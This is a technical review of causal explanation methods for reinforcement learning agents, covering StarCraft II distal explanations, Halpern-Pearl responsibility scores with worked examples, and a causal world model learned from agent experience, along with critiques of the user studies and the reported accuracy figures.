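The model of the agent's choices is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. During the agent's training, the system stores each state with the action taken in it, and fits the tree to predict the action from the state. The researchers limit the number of end points to the number of available actions. With four actions in StarCraft II, the tree can have at most three tests.

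In the paper's example, the agent builds a supply depot when it has at most 5 units and more than 2 barracks. These two tests are the tree's reasons for the action. Limiting the tree to one leaf per action keeps the reasons short, but allows only one set of them for each action. If an agent built depots in two quite different situations, the tree could represent only one of them.

The causal graph then filters the reasons. To answer a "why?" question, the system keeps only the tested variables that also lie on the causal chain from the action to its rewards, and adds the reward variables. The chain for building a depot runs from depots to the agent's units, and on to destroyed units and buildings. The variable it shares with the tree is the number of units. (The original version of the paper gives barracks as the shared variable, although in the first system's graph barracks aren't on this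 chain.)

This filter can remove the true reason for an action. Suppose the coffee robot fetches its umbrella whenever it has no coffee. A tree fitted to its behaviour would correctly test whether the robot has coffee, but the system would discard that variable because it isn't on the causal chain from fetching an umbrella to staying dry. The explanation would keep only the reward and omit the one variable that triggers the action. Because the filter keeps only reasons that make causal sense, its explanations are a poor way to find out that an agent is acting on an irrelevant variable.

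For "why not?" questions, the system changes the situation slightly and checks whether the tree's prediction changes. Suppose the agent has 3 barracks and builds a depot, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The system starts with the test closest to the leaf, "more than 2 barracks", and moves the value just past the boundary to 1.99. The tree now predicts "build barracks". Barracks are also on the causal chain of the rejected action, so the explanation contrasts the actual 3 with 1.99, meaning that the agent would have built barracks if it had had 2 or fewer.

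This is a clearer contrast than the first system's "optimal" values, because it identifies a change that would alter the predicted choice. But it describes the tree, so it applies to the agent only where the two agree. As printed, the procedure takes the agent's action as an input but omits the alternative the person asked about, and it has no step to check that the altered situation leads to that alternative.

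The last component, a small recurrent neural network, predicts the distal action. This type of network processes a sequence one step at a time, and this one has a hidden layer of 10 units. It takes a series of past states and actions and outputs a later action and that action's expected cumulative reward. The training sequences end in actions that come last in a causal chain, such as attacking. The system mentions the predicted action only if it also appears in the current action's causal chain.

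An explanation that one action "enables" another is based on the network's prediction of the later action and on the hand-drawn graph, which places that action downstream of the earlier one. Neither shows that the later action depended on the earlier one. Testing that would require an intervention, such as preventing the agent from building barracks and checking whether it could still train marines. The rules of the game make barracks a requirement for marines, but many pairs of actions have no such rule.

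### The marine example

In the paper's full example, an agent trains a marine when an observer might have expected it to build barracks. The relevant variable is the number of units, which is 10 in the actual case and 5 in the counterfactual. The network predicts that the agent will attack.

The first system's answer is that training a marine is more desirable because it gives the agent more units, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. The distal answer is that the agent has fewer units than "the optimal number 18", so training a marine is more desirable to enable an attack, with the same goal.

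The distal version is more informative because it gives a number that a viewer can compare with the screen and names an action to watch for. But Madumal and colleagues don't explain where the 18 comes from. The calculation contrasts 10 with 5, and neither number appears in the sentence.

A tree with the following three tests would fit all the numbers in the paper's examples, although this is a reconstruction.

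| Number of units | Further condition | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 2 barracks or fewer | Build barracks |
| 5 or fewer | More than 2 barracks | Build supply depot |
| 6 to 18 | None | Train marine |
| More than 18 | None | Attack |

If the tree looked like this, the agent would stop training and attack at 18 units. "Fewer than 18 units" would then be accurate about the tree, but it would explain why the agent trained a marine rather than attacking. The question was why it didn't build barracks, and the reason is that the army has already grown past 5 units. The number 18 would be "optimal" only in the sense that this agent tends to switch there.

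The word "enable" is also doubtful here. An agent with 10 units can presumably attack already, so another marine makes the attack stronger or more likely. That is a looser relationship than the one between barracks and marines.

### Predicting actions with the tree

The researchers repeated the action-prediction test on the same six tasks. The table compares the tree with the best result from the three ways of fitting the first system's equations. It also includes an unrestricted tree, which could grow until each leaf contained only one action. All figures are percentages of actions predicted correctly.

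| Task | Best action influence model | Small tree | Unrestricted tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| MountainCar | 69.7 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Taxi | 74.2 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| LunarLander | 72.1 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| StarCraft II | 94.7 | 97.4 | 86.0 |

The small tree did better on every task, by 19 percentage points on MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill) but by less than one on LunarLander. Letting the tree grow improved accuracy little, and on StarCraft II it reduced accuracy by 11 points, probably because the larger tree fitted details specific to its training data. The small tree is therefore a reasonable choice for accuracy as well as readability.

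The tree's win is unsurprising because the researchers trained it to predict actions, which is what the test measures. The first system instead fitted equations to other variables and then predicted the action from the largest error. The two systems may also have been tested on different agents. The first system's scores match those in the 2020 AAAI paper to the last decimal, which suggests that the researchers reused them, and the two papers list different training algorithms for the StarCraft II agent (A2C and A3C).

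The scores also apply only to the tree. The causal graph plays no part in predicting the action, so reversing every arrow in it would not change the scores. The researchers report no accuracy for the recurrent network, which supplies the distal action that the system is named after, so a user who sees "to enable the action attack" has no figure for how often the attack follows.

The original version of the paper describes the test as a sign of how well the model represents the problem. The revision describes it more accurately, as a measure of how faithfully the surrogate policy matches the real one.

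### The study with 90 people

The researchers then tested the explanations on 90 people in the United States, again through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They excluded 16 others for rushing or giving meaningless answers. Participants rated their StarCraft II experience at 1.47 out of 5 on average. They could earn a bonus for accurate predictions.

Each participant went through one scenario with no explanations, one with plain causal explanations from the first system, and one with distal explanations. The pairing of scenarios with explanation conditions varied between participants, so 30 people saw each combination, and the order was random. In every scenario, participants watched four clips and asked "why?" or "why not?" questions, then answered four prediction questions about new clips.

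The adversarial scenario was the simplified match from the first study. In the rescue scenario, the agent had to find a missing unit and fly it back to base while avoiding or destroying enemies. In the collaborative scenario, a fissure divided the map between the agent and the participant. They had to work together on a series of buildings to produce an "elite" unit, which the participant then had to transport to a base. In this scenario, participants were asked "What would you do next?" instead of "What will the agent do next?", and the correct answer was the action that best supported the agent.

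| Scenario | No explanation | Plain causal | Distal | Distal against none (p) | Distal against plain causal (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% | <0.001 | 0.325 |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% | 0.010 | 0.221 |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% | <0.001 | <0.001 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the p-values come from pairwise t-tests. For the adversarial scenario, the paper gives the plain causal figure as 0.53 in one comparison and 0.50 in another. The 0.50 is almost certainly a misprint, because the original version lists 64 correct answers out of 120 (53%), and the test statistics in both comparisons match that count.

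Distal explanations outperformed no explanation in all three scenarios. They outperformed plain causal explanations by 7 percentage points in the adversarial scenario and 9 in the rescue scenario, differences too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. In the collaborative scenario, the advantage over plain causal explanations was 31 points, far too large to be due to chance or to making many comparisons.

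Plain causal explanations did better than no explanation only in the adversarial scenario, and whether they did so even there depends on the test. This weakens the 120-person study's conclusion that a causal chain by itself improves people's understanding of an agent.

Ratings of the explanations followed a similar pattern. In the collaborative scenario, about 40% of ratings for distal explanations were the maximum of 5, compared with about 20% for plain causal ones. The difference was significant on all four scales (completeness, detail, satisfaction and understanding). In the adversarial scenario, only the rating for detail differed significantly (56% against 40%). In the rescue scenario, no ratings differed significantly, and plain causal explanations received slightly more top ratings on three of the four scales.

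### Why the collaborative task might differ

Madumal and colleagues leave open why distal explanations helped so much more in the collaborative task. One plausible reason is that the task consists largely of meeting prerequisites. A participant deciding what to build next benefits from hearing that one building makes another possible. A plain causal explanation omits this, so the participant has to work it out from the video.

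If this is right, the study's best result is mostly about the task. Participants had to choose their own action, and they could do that well by learning which buildings depend on which, without learning much about how the agent makes decisions. This knowledge of the world is useful to a teammate, but the main argument for adding the decision tree was that such knowledge doesn't explain the policy. In the other two scenarios, participants had to predict what the agent would do, and the distal explanations had no clear advantage over the plain ones.

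The study also can't show which component helped. Distal explanations differ from plain causal ones in using the tree to choose the relevant variable and the recurrent network to name a later action. A further group given the tree's reasons without the later action would have separated the two effects. The later action may have mattered more, since the benefit was greatest in the scenarios where prerequisites were most important.

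The researchers acknowledge that common sense may have helped participants, particularly in the rescue and adversarial scenarios. In the rescue scenario, participants without explanations were right 62% of the time, which left less room for improvement. StarCraft II experience had no detectable relationship with scores (p = 0.133).

### The graph remains hand-drawn

The second system still needs a person to supply its causal graph. The researchers drew one for each StarCraft II scenario and each of the five benchmark tasks, and they concede that this may become infeasible in larger domains. An error in the graph would also affect more of the system than it did in the first one, because the graph now determines which of the tree's reasons a user sees, where the recurrent network's training sequences end, and whether the system mentions a predicted action.

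Madumal and colleagues treat building a causal graph as a separate problem from explaining an agent with one. Existing methods for discovering causes in data could help, but they see a particular opportunity in reinforcement learning because the agent generates its own data. It could explore in ways chosen to reveal what causes what, such as trying an action in situations where its policy would normally avoid it. Their proposed next step is to learn the graph this way during training.

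## Finding causes in the computation that chose the action

Both StarCraft II systems need a person to draw the causal graph. No one has to draw it when an agent's designers have written down its rewards and transition probabilities, because the policy can be calculated from them and the steps of that calculation already form a graph. Nashed and Goldman, with Saaduddin Mahmud and Shlomo Zilberstein, built an explanation method on this idea in 2022. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) extended that work with error rates, a comparison with a rival method and a second user study.

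An arrow in the graph means that one quantity is used to calculate another. The equations determine the arrows, so nobody has to guess them or test them against data. But the graph doesn't show whether the designers' numbers are right. If a car's planner assumes that other drivers always let it merge, an explanation could correctly give that assumption as the reason for a lane change that is about to go wrong.

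### Two layered graphs

The method sorts the nodes into layers, from Sᵏ at the top to S⁰ at the bottom, and every arrow runs from one layer to the next one down. The top layer contains the candidate causes, X, and the bottom layer contains the event to be explained, φ. For the question "why a and not a′?", the event is

φ = ⟨[π(s) = a], [π(s) = a′]⟩ = ⟨True, False⟩,

meaning that the policy π picks a in state s and doesn't pick a′. Because of the layers, an algorithm can look for the causes of φ in S¹, then for the causes of those causes in S², and so on up to X.

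One version is the three-layer graph introduced earlier, in which state factors, such as the car's lane, lead to an action through a fixed policy. The method works with any policy, including a bad one or a neural network, because it only needs to look up what the policy does in each state.

The other version follows value iteration, a standard way of solving the Bellman equation by updating state values until they settle. Rewards, transition probabilities and state values are all nodes, and only the discount factor γ is treated as background. The last step picks the action with the highest expected value. (The equation printed for this step omits the immediate reward, presumably by mistake.) Higher layers contain quantities from further in the future, so the arrows run backwards in time. For example, the calculation uses a reward to choose the action, even though the robot collects that reward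 only after acting.

For a model-free network, only the state-factor version is available.

### One action, several answers

In the researchers' demonstration, a robot crosses a grid with four goals while a countdown runs towards a breakdown. Goals 1 to 4 are worth 80, −50, −40 and 100 points. At the cell (5, 3), going left leads towards goal 2 with probability 0.6 and goal 1 with probability 0.4. Going right leads towards goal 3 with probability 0.99 and goal 4 with probability 0.01. The robot goes left, and the causes of this choice depend on which component of the decision problem the question is about.

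| Component | Points for a repair | Causes of going left, with responsibility scores |
|---|---|---|
| State factors | 2 | The location (0.60); being on ordinary ground |
| Rewards | 2 | Goal 3's reward (0.55) |
| Rewards | −1 | Goal 3's reward (0.55); goal 1's reward (0.30) |
| Transition probabilities | −1 | The odds when going right (0.66); the odds when going left (0.56) |
| Future states | −1 | The routes to goal 1 |

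Rough arithmetic explains the method's answers about rewards when a repair carries a one-point penalty. Ignoring discounting and the small penalty for each step, going left is worth 0.6 × (−50) + 0.4 × 80 = 2, and going right is worth 0.99 × (−40) + 0.01 × 100 = −38.6. The robot would go right if goal 3 were worth more than about 1, goal 1 less than about −21.5, or goal 2 less than about −118. The method only tries rewards between −100 and 100, so it doesn't count goal 2 as a cause, though it would with a wide enough range.

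When a repair earns 2 points, the robot repairs itself over and over at a service point and never reaches goal 1, so goal 1's reward drops off the list of causes. Nashed and colleagues present this as detecting a badly specified objective. But the actual mistake is the repair reward, which isn't on the list because the robot goes left at (5, 3) under either value of that reward. To find the mistake, a designer would have to notice that goal 1 was missing or ask why the robot keeps repairing itself.

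### Weak and actual causes

Checking whether an event would have happened without something can miss a cause. Halpern and Pearl give an example in *Causes and Explanations*. Two fires are advancing on a house, and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. Fire A is clearly the cause, even though the house would have burned down without it. Halpern and Pearl therefore test whether the event depends on the cause under a contingency, which is a hypothetical change to something else. If firefighters had arrived too late to stop fire A but in time to stop fire B, the house's survival would have depended on whether there was a fire A.

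Nashed and colleagues adopt Halpern and Pearl's definition. Let u be the fixed background, x the actual values of X, and W a set of other variables, called the witness. Square brackets mark interventions, and "⊨" means "makes true". Then X = x is a weak cause of φ if there are alternative values x′ for X and some values w for W such that:

1. u ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. Both the cause and the event actually occur.
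2. (a) u ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. Changing X and the witness together prevents the event.
   (b) u ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z ← z] φ for every part W′ of the witness, with w′ its values in w, and every set Z of remaining variables held at their actual values z. Changing the witness without changing X does not prevent the event.

Condition 2b rules out contingencies that would have changed the outcome by themselves. An actual cause is a weak cause that contains no smaller weak cause.

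In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern turned this yes-or-no verdict into a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the event depends on X. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other votes would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each winning voter's responsibility is 1.

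### A responsibility score by hand

The method's main algorithm, MeanRESP, combines the size of the witness with how often a change to X alters the action. For each candidate X, it works as follows:

1. Start with an empty witness, of size β = 0.
2. Go through every witness of size β and every assignment of values to it. Let t be the number of assignments.
3. Discard an assignment if it, or any part of it, changes the action while X keeps its actual value.
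4. For each remaining assignment, try every alternative value of X. Each time the action changes, add 1/d to a running total σ, where d is the number of values X can take.
5. Compute the responsibility score ρ = σ / (t(1 + β)). If it is above zero, report X as a cause and stop. Otherwise, increase β by 1 and go back to step 2.

Suppose the coffee robot fetches an umbrella if it doesn't have one and either it is raining or the forecast predicts rain. Today it is raining (Rn = 1), the forecast predicts rain (Fc = 1) and the robot has no umbrella (Umb = 0), so it fetches one.

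For Umb, an empty witness is enough. Giving the robot an umbrella changes the action, so σ = 1/2, t = 1 and ρ = 1/2.

For Rn, nothing changes with an empty witness, because the forecast still predicts rain. At β = 1, there are four assignments.

| Witness | Action if Rn = 1 | Action if Rn = 0 | Added to σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fc = 1 | Fetch | Fetch | 0 |
| Fc = 0 | Fetch | Don't fetch | 1/2 |
| Umb = 0 | Fetch | Fetch | 0 |
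| Umb = 1 | Don't fetch | Discarded at step 3 | 0 |

The rain's score is ρ = (1/2) / (4 × 2) = 1/16, and by symmetry the forecast also scores 1/16. The rain would have scored 1/2 if the forecast had been dry, so a factor can score much lower when another factor supports the same action. No two-valued factor can score above 1/2, because d includes its current value.

Together, the rain and the forecast score 1/4, because one of their four combinations (no rain and none predicted) changes the action. This is higher than either scores alone, but the pair isn't an actual cause because each member is already a weak cause.

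MeanRESP tries every combination of values, including impossible ones. In the grid example, it counts being on ordinary ground as a cause of going left because the robot would repair itself if (5, 3) were a service point, but the map has no service point there. Chockler and Halpern mention a refinement of the definition that allows only contingencies from an approved list. Such a restriction matters more for a trained network, because its behaviour in situations that never arose in training may be arbitrary.

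### Exact answers, costs and approximations

The state-factor graph gives exact answers for any MDP with discrete states. The graph of rewards, transitions and values gives exact answers when the problem has a finite horizon (a fixed number of steps) and the rewards and probabilities have been rounded to a finite list of values. Without a fixed horizon, the arrows can form loops. For example, if a robot can move back and forth between two cells, each cell's value depends on the other's. A finite horizon removes the loop because "cell A with three steps left" and "cell A with one step left" become separate nodes.

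Exact answers take a lot of computation because MeanRESP tries every subset of factors. Nashed and Goldman give a worst-case running time proportional to 2²ⁿ × D, where n is the number of factors and D is the number of combinations of their values. With two-valued factors, each additional factor multiplies 2²ⁿ × D by eight, so it grows from 512 for three factors to about a billion for ten. The algorithm usually finishes much faster than the worst case, but the exact version still slowed sharply in timing tests on LunarLander as the number of factors rose from two to eight.

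The researchers offer several ways to reduce the computation. The method can ignore states beyond a chosen number of steps and delete the arrows that form loops. It can also exploit regularities. If a robot is equally likely to slip everywhere, the method can vary a single slip probability instead of every transition, often without losing exactness. Limiting the size of the witness also saves time, but misses causes with low responsibility. For questions about future states, a beam search keeps only the few most influential states at each step. It measures a future state's influence by the share of the current state's value that comes from it. This measure is a heuristic and doesn't test whether the state meets the definition of a cause.

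The remaining option is to sample witnesses and values at random. Sampling never yields a false cause, because the score rises only when a sampled change satisfies the definition. It can miss a real cause, with probability at most (1 − ρ)ᴺ after N samples. In the umbrella example, this limit is about 4% for the rain after 50 samples and 0.1% for the missing umbrella after 10.

Estimating the score accurately takes longer. The probability of an error of √(ερ) or more is at most 2e^(−εN/3k), where k is the number of other factors and ε sets the size of the error. With eight factors and a true score ρ of 1/2, it takes about 3,900 samples to be 95% sure from this formula that the error is below 0.1. Sampling tends to identify the most important causes first. In a test on a classifier trained on congressional voting records, the top two causes were correct after 10 samples and the top five after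 95.

### Responsibility and Shapley values

Shapley values are a popular way to divide credit for a model's output among its inputs. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. For a policy, a factor's Shapley value is the average effect of changing that factor, taken over witnesses of every size. MeanRESP can be written as a similar average in which each effect is divided by 1 + β, so situations closer to the actual one count more.

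*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) shows a limitation of the smallest-change approach with an example in which players 1 and 3 can together bring about an outcome, and so can players 2 and 3. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives all three players a responsibility of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. A Shapley-based measure takes both pairs into account.

The table compares the measures for the umbrella example. The averages assume that each factor is equally likely to take either value. The table includes two forms of MeanRESP because the 2025 article describes the algorithm as counting witnesses of all sizes, but its pseudocode stops at the smallest size that works.

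| Measure | No umbrella | Rain | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MeanRESP, smallest witness | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| MeanRESP, averaged over all sizes | 0.292 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Shapley value | 0.458 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Nashed and colleagues state that a single factor's responsibility score never exceeds its Shapley value. This is true of the averaged scores in the table, but not in general. Suppose two switches are both on, and a robot acts only when they match. Each switch has a Shapley value of 0.25 and an averaged responsibility of about 0.31. The proof omits cases where the witness prevents the action and changing the factor restores it. Such cases lower the Shapley value but not the responsibility score.

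The researchers also compared the measures on 60 states from each of four environments, with policies from value iteration or deep Q-learning. They tested Halpern and Pearl's original definition of a cause, which applies condition 2b only to the whole witness, and their updated definition, which applies the condition to every part of the witness. The figures are average correlations between the scores.

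| Environment | Original and updated | Original and Shapley | Updated and Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| LunarLander | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Taxi | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Blackjack | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

In LunarLander and Taxi, the original definition of cause agreed more closely with Shapley values than with the updated definition. The choice of definition can therefore matter as much as the choice between causes and Shapley values, and the experiment has no correct answer to judge them against. The lists of top factors that a user would see differed by roughly 10 to 20% on average.

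### Which explanations people preferred

For the 2022 study, the researchers recruited 189 people in the United States and Canada through the online platform Prolific. Participants watched three clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each clip, they ranked seven explanations of the car's behaviour by how well they felt each would help someone understand it. Four explanations came from the researchers' framework, one for each component (state factors, rewards, transition probabilities and future states). The other three came from heuristic methods by Elizalde and colleagues (state factors), Khan and colleagues (rewards), and Wang and colleagues (transition probabilities). All seven used the same "The car did this because…" template.

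| Rank | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 (tied) | Framework: state factors; framework: future states |
| 3 | Elizalde and colleagues: state factors |
| 4 (tied) | Framework: rewards; framework: transition probabilities |
| 6 | Khan and colleagues: rewards |
| 7 | Wang and colleagues: transition probabilities |

The differences between ranks were significant (p < 0.0001). For each component that both kinds of method covered, people preferred the causal explanation. But they preferred a heuristic explanation about state factors to causal ones about rewards or transition probabilities, so the subject of an explanation mattered at least as much as the method. The future-state explanations, which tied for first, came from the beam search, so they didn't rely on the formal definition of a cause.

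People may also have preferred the causal explanations partly because they were more detailed. In the researchers' example, the heuristic explanation for a move to the right was only that the car had been in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in that lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. People might prefer the longer explanation whichever method produced it.

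The 2025 article adds a study of 199 people, who rated individual explanations from the framework on a five-point scale for trust, understanding and necessity. Some were told they were passengers, and others that they were drivers who could take control. The two groups' ratings differed significantly only for explanations about future states (p = 0.005). Ratings of trust and understanding were strongly correlated (r = 0.68), and the most common response was "somewhat agree".

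Both studies measured opinions. Participants in the second rated their own understanding but did not have to predict what the car would do, and the study had no comparison group without explanations. Nashed and colleagues leave tests of people's mental models to future work.

The researchers also asked the people in the driver's role whether they would take control after seeing each explanation. Explanations about state factors prompted the fewest takeovers, and explanations about rewards the most. The state-factor explanations may have reassured people appropriately or made them complacent. The article doesn't report whether taking over would have been the right decision in any of the clips.

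## A causal world model learned from data

Nashed and Goldman's richer graph requires the rewards and transition probabilities to be written down, and the StarCraft II systems require an expert to draw the arrows. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Zhongwei Yu, Jingqing Ruan and Dengpeng Xing learned the arrows from the agent's own experience. The resulting world model predicts what each action will do to the environment and can also help train the agent.

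People still have to choose the nodes, which the researchers acknowledge is a weakness. For their main example, Build-Marine, they reduced StarCraft II's hundreds of variables to six: the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, the amount of money, and the game time. At each step, the agent chooses to build workers, marines, barracks, depots or nothing, and simple rules carry out the order. The agent has 15 minutes and earns one point for each new marine. The user supplies the reward function, so the system learns only how the variables change.

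### One test for each possible arrow

The system draws an arrow from a present variable uᵢ, which can be part of the state or the action, to a next-step variable vⱼ according to this rule:

uᵢ is a parent of vⱼ if and only if uᵢ ⊥̸ vⱼ | u₋ᵢ

Here u₋ᵢ stands for all the other present variables, and "⊥̸" means "is not independent of". So there is an arrow from uᵢ to vⱼ if uᵢ helps to predict vⱼ once all the other present variables are known.

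For example, the agent builds more depots as the game goes on, so game time alone predicts the number of depots quite well. But game time adds nothing to the prediction once the current number of depots and the action are known. If there are 7 depots and the agent is building none, there will be 7 at the next step, whether the game is in its third minute or its twelfth. The current number and the action both improve the prediction, so the graph has arrows from them to the next number of depots, but none from game time.

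The system applies the rule using a procedure from *Fast Conditional Independence Test for Vector Variables with Large Sample Sizes* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2018). The procedure trains one decision tree to predict vⱼ from all the present variables and another to predict it without uᵢ. It compares their errors on held-out data, repeats this over several random splits, and calculates a p-value. A small p-value means that uᵢ improved the predictions by more than chance would explain. The system draws an arrow when the p-value is below a threshold, η.

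The test can miss real causes. Chalupka and colleagues found that it can fail on small samples and becomes reliable somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 samples. It also misses a variable that changes only the spread of an outcome. Gusty wind, for instance, might scatter a spacecraft's landing position without shifting the average. Both trees would then predict the same average position and make errors of the same size, so the graph would have no arrow from the wind to the landing position.

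### Why the graph has two layers

Independence tests often can't determine which way an arrow points. In this system, arrows between time steps point forward, because a future variable can't affect a present one. The researchers rule out arrows between next-step variables by assuming that, given the present state and action, each is produced independently of the others. The graph then has two layers, present and next-step, and each possible arrow needs only one test. Build-Marine has seven inputs (six state variables and the action) and six outputs, so it takes 42 tests.

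The assumption fails if one chance event affects two outputs. Suppose an order to build a depot sometimes fails at random. The number of depots at the next step and the money left over would both depend on whether the order failed, so they would remain statistically dependent even given the current state and the action.

An appendix proves that the rule finds the correct parents, whichever policy produced the data, if this assumption holds and the data are "faithful", meaning that no coincidence hides a real dependence. An agent with no randomness in its choices breaks the faithfulness condition. If it always takes the same action in the same state, the action adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the state, so the rule gives the action no arrows.

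In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), causal discovery became harder as the share of random actions fell towards zero, and the standard PC algorithm returned incomplete or unreliable graphs. Yu and colleagues added noise to the actions of an agent they had already trained when they collected data from it.

The running time of the tests grows with the cube of the number of variables, so doubling the variables multiplies it by about eight. Zhang and colleagues, who published a faster method in 2026, call such tests "extremely time-consuming". They cite a worst case that grows faster than the cube, but it appears to apply to methods that must also search for the variables to hold fixed. The two-layer assumption makes that search unnecessary.

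### How much a variable matters under each action

The learned graph combines the arrows for all actions, so it includes an arrow from money to the next number of barracks, even though money affects that number only when the agent is trying to build some. An action influence model, as Madumal and colleagues defined it, keeps the arrows for each action separate. The direct way to learn one is to split the data by action and run causal discovery on each part. Splitting leaves less data for each graph, and it is impossible when an action can take any value in a range, like an engine's throttle.

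Yu and colleagues instead fit one neural network for each next-step variable and use its attention weights, which they call influence weights, to separate the actions. For a given output, the weight of parent variable i is

αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σₘ exp(kₘ · q))

where the sum runs over all the state variables that are parents of that output. The vector kᵢ is learned for variable i, and the vector q is calculated from the action alone. Their product, kᵢ · q, is a score for how relevant the variable is under that action. The action gets a weight of its own, 1 divided by the same denominator, so the weights add up to 1. The network multiplies each variable's contribution by its weight and turns the total into a prediction.

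The table gives invented scores for the next number of barracks.

| Parent | Score, building barracks | Weight | Score, training marines | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barracks now | 1 | 0.37 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 0.37 | −2 | 0.006 |
| Money | 0 | 0.13 | −2 | 0.006 |
| The action | | 0.13 | | 0.05 |

The system keeps an arrow under a given action only if its weight is above a second threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, depots and money would have arrows to barracks when the agent builds barracks, but not when it trains marines.

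The weights depend on the action but not on the situation. Money gets the same weight whether the agent has 50 minerals or 5,000, although it limits construction only when it is short. A weight is also not a treatment effect, because a variable can have a large weight even if its contribution barely changes with its value.

### Why the agent builds supply depots

To explain an action, the system uses the world model and the agent's policy to simulate the most likely next few steps from the current state, or it can use the real steps if they were recorded. For each step, it draws the arrows that apply under the action taken. For the action being explained, it keeps only arrows into variables that the action can affect. It then finds every path from the starting state to a reward, and these paths form the causal chain.

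The later actions in these explanations come from the policy or from the record of play. This improves on the first StarCraft II system, whose explanations relied on later actions that the agent might never take.

Yu and colleagues give this example from Build-Marine, in which the agent starts by building supply depots.

| Step | Marines | Barracks | Depots | Money | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
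| Now | 0 | 1 | 7 | 505 | Build supply depots |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 330 | Build barracks |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 11 | 465 | Build barracks |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 11 | 430 | Build marines |

At the fourth step, there are 6 marines and the agent earns a reward of 6. The short explanation is that the agent builds supply depots because this will eventually raise the number of marines from 0 to 6. According to the researchers, the chain shows that the agent builds the depots so that it can build barracks and have enough supplies for marines.

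The game requires a depot before the first barracks, but this agent already had seven depots and a barracks. The explanation about supplies could be right, because depots limit the total number of workers and marines. However, the example doesn't give the number of workers, so a reader can't tell whether seven depots would have been enough for six marines. The arrows describe the rules of the game correctly, but the agent might have got its six marines without the four extra depots.

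The system could test whether the new depots were necessary by answering a "why not?" question. For such questions, it replaces the first action with the alternative, simulates the following steps with the same policy, and compares the two explanations. If the agent started with barracks in the simulation and still had six marines by the fourth step, the new depots were not necessary. The researchers define this comparison in an appendix but don't apply it to the depots.

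As in the first StarCraft II system, no arrow in the graph runs from the state to an action, so the chain doesn't show what made the agent choose depots at that moment.

### Recovering a known graph

To check the arrows, Yu and colleagues wrote a small artificial environment whose causal graph they knew. It has five state variables and one action with four options. One of its equations is

x₃′ = x₃ + (x₁, x₂, 5 or 10, depending on the action) + noise

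so x₁ affects the next value of x₃ under one action, x₂ affects it under another, and neither does under the remaining two. The environment also contains misleading correlations. For example, x₁ and a separate counter both rise over time, although neither affects the other.

| Method | Accuracy in recovering the dependencies |
|---|---|
| Causal discovery followed by attention weights | 99.3% |
| Separate causal discovery for each action | 97.0% |
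| Attention weights alone | 90.0% |

The paper doesn't define accuracy, which makes the scores hard to interpret. With five present and five next-step variables, each action has 25 possible arrows, which makes 100 in all, and the equations contain 26 of them. If the score counts all 100, a graph with no arrows would get 74%. Under the same assumption, attention alone would make about ten mistakes, separate discovery would make three, and the combined method would make fewer than one on average.

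In Build-Marine, for example, attention without the independence tests gave the game time a weight of about 0.78 in predicting the number of depots when the agent was building depots. This would produce the mistaken explanation that there will be 4 depots because the game time is 140. In the graph based on independence tests, the game time affects only the next game time.

Comparing the learned arrows with a known graph tests causal structure more directly than predicting the agent's actions does. But the artificial environment suited the method, because the system could observe every relevant variable and the noise in each equation was independent, as the two-layer assumption requires. The test also covers only the environment, not the agent's reasons.

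### The missing arrow from workers to money

Workers in StarCraft II collect minerals, so more workers bring in more money. But the graph learned in Build-Marine has no arrow from workers to money. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent had explored too little, building additional workers too rarely for the data to show their effect.

This makes the graph useful for diagnosis. A developer who knows the game can see that the arrow should be there, and could then make the agent build more workers during training.

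A reader who took the graph as a picture of the game would wrongly conclude that workers bring in no money and building them is a waste. If someone asked why the agent didn't build workers, the system would find no path from workers through money to marines. Its answer would encourage the mistake by making a gap in the agent's experience look like a sensible strategy.

The gap may also have perpetuated itself. The agent's policy learns from simulated play inside the world model, where extra workers bring no extra income. The agent therefore has little incentive to build them, so the real games provide little new evidence about them. The early graphs are especially likely to have gaps because training adds only 120 real steps per round in Build-Marine. Reaching 1,000 steps takes nine rounds, and that is only the low end of the range in which Chalupka and colleagues found their test reliable.

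The researchers don't test their diagnosis, which would require making the agent build workers at random and checking whether the arrow appears. The number of workers may also have risen in step with the clock. Each variable would then add no information once the other was known, so the independence tests would not produce an arrow from either one to money.

Their other main example, LunarLander-Continuous, in which the agent lands a spacecraft using two throttles, has a similar gap. The system correctly learned from 150,000 recorded steps that the throttles change the craft's velocities, which in turn change its angle and its distance from the target. But it found no causes for whether the craft comes to rest. The researchers say the policy provided too few opportunities to reveal them, then conclude that coming to rest is not an important consideration in the policy. That doesn't follow,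 because the agent is rewarded for coming to rest, and a lack of data about the causes is little evidence of whether that reward shaped the policy.

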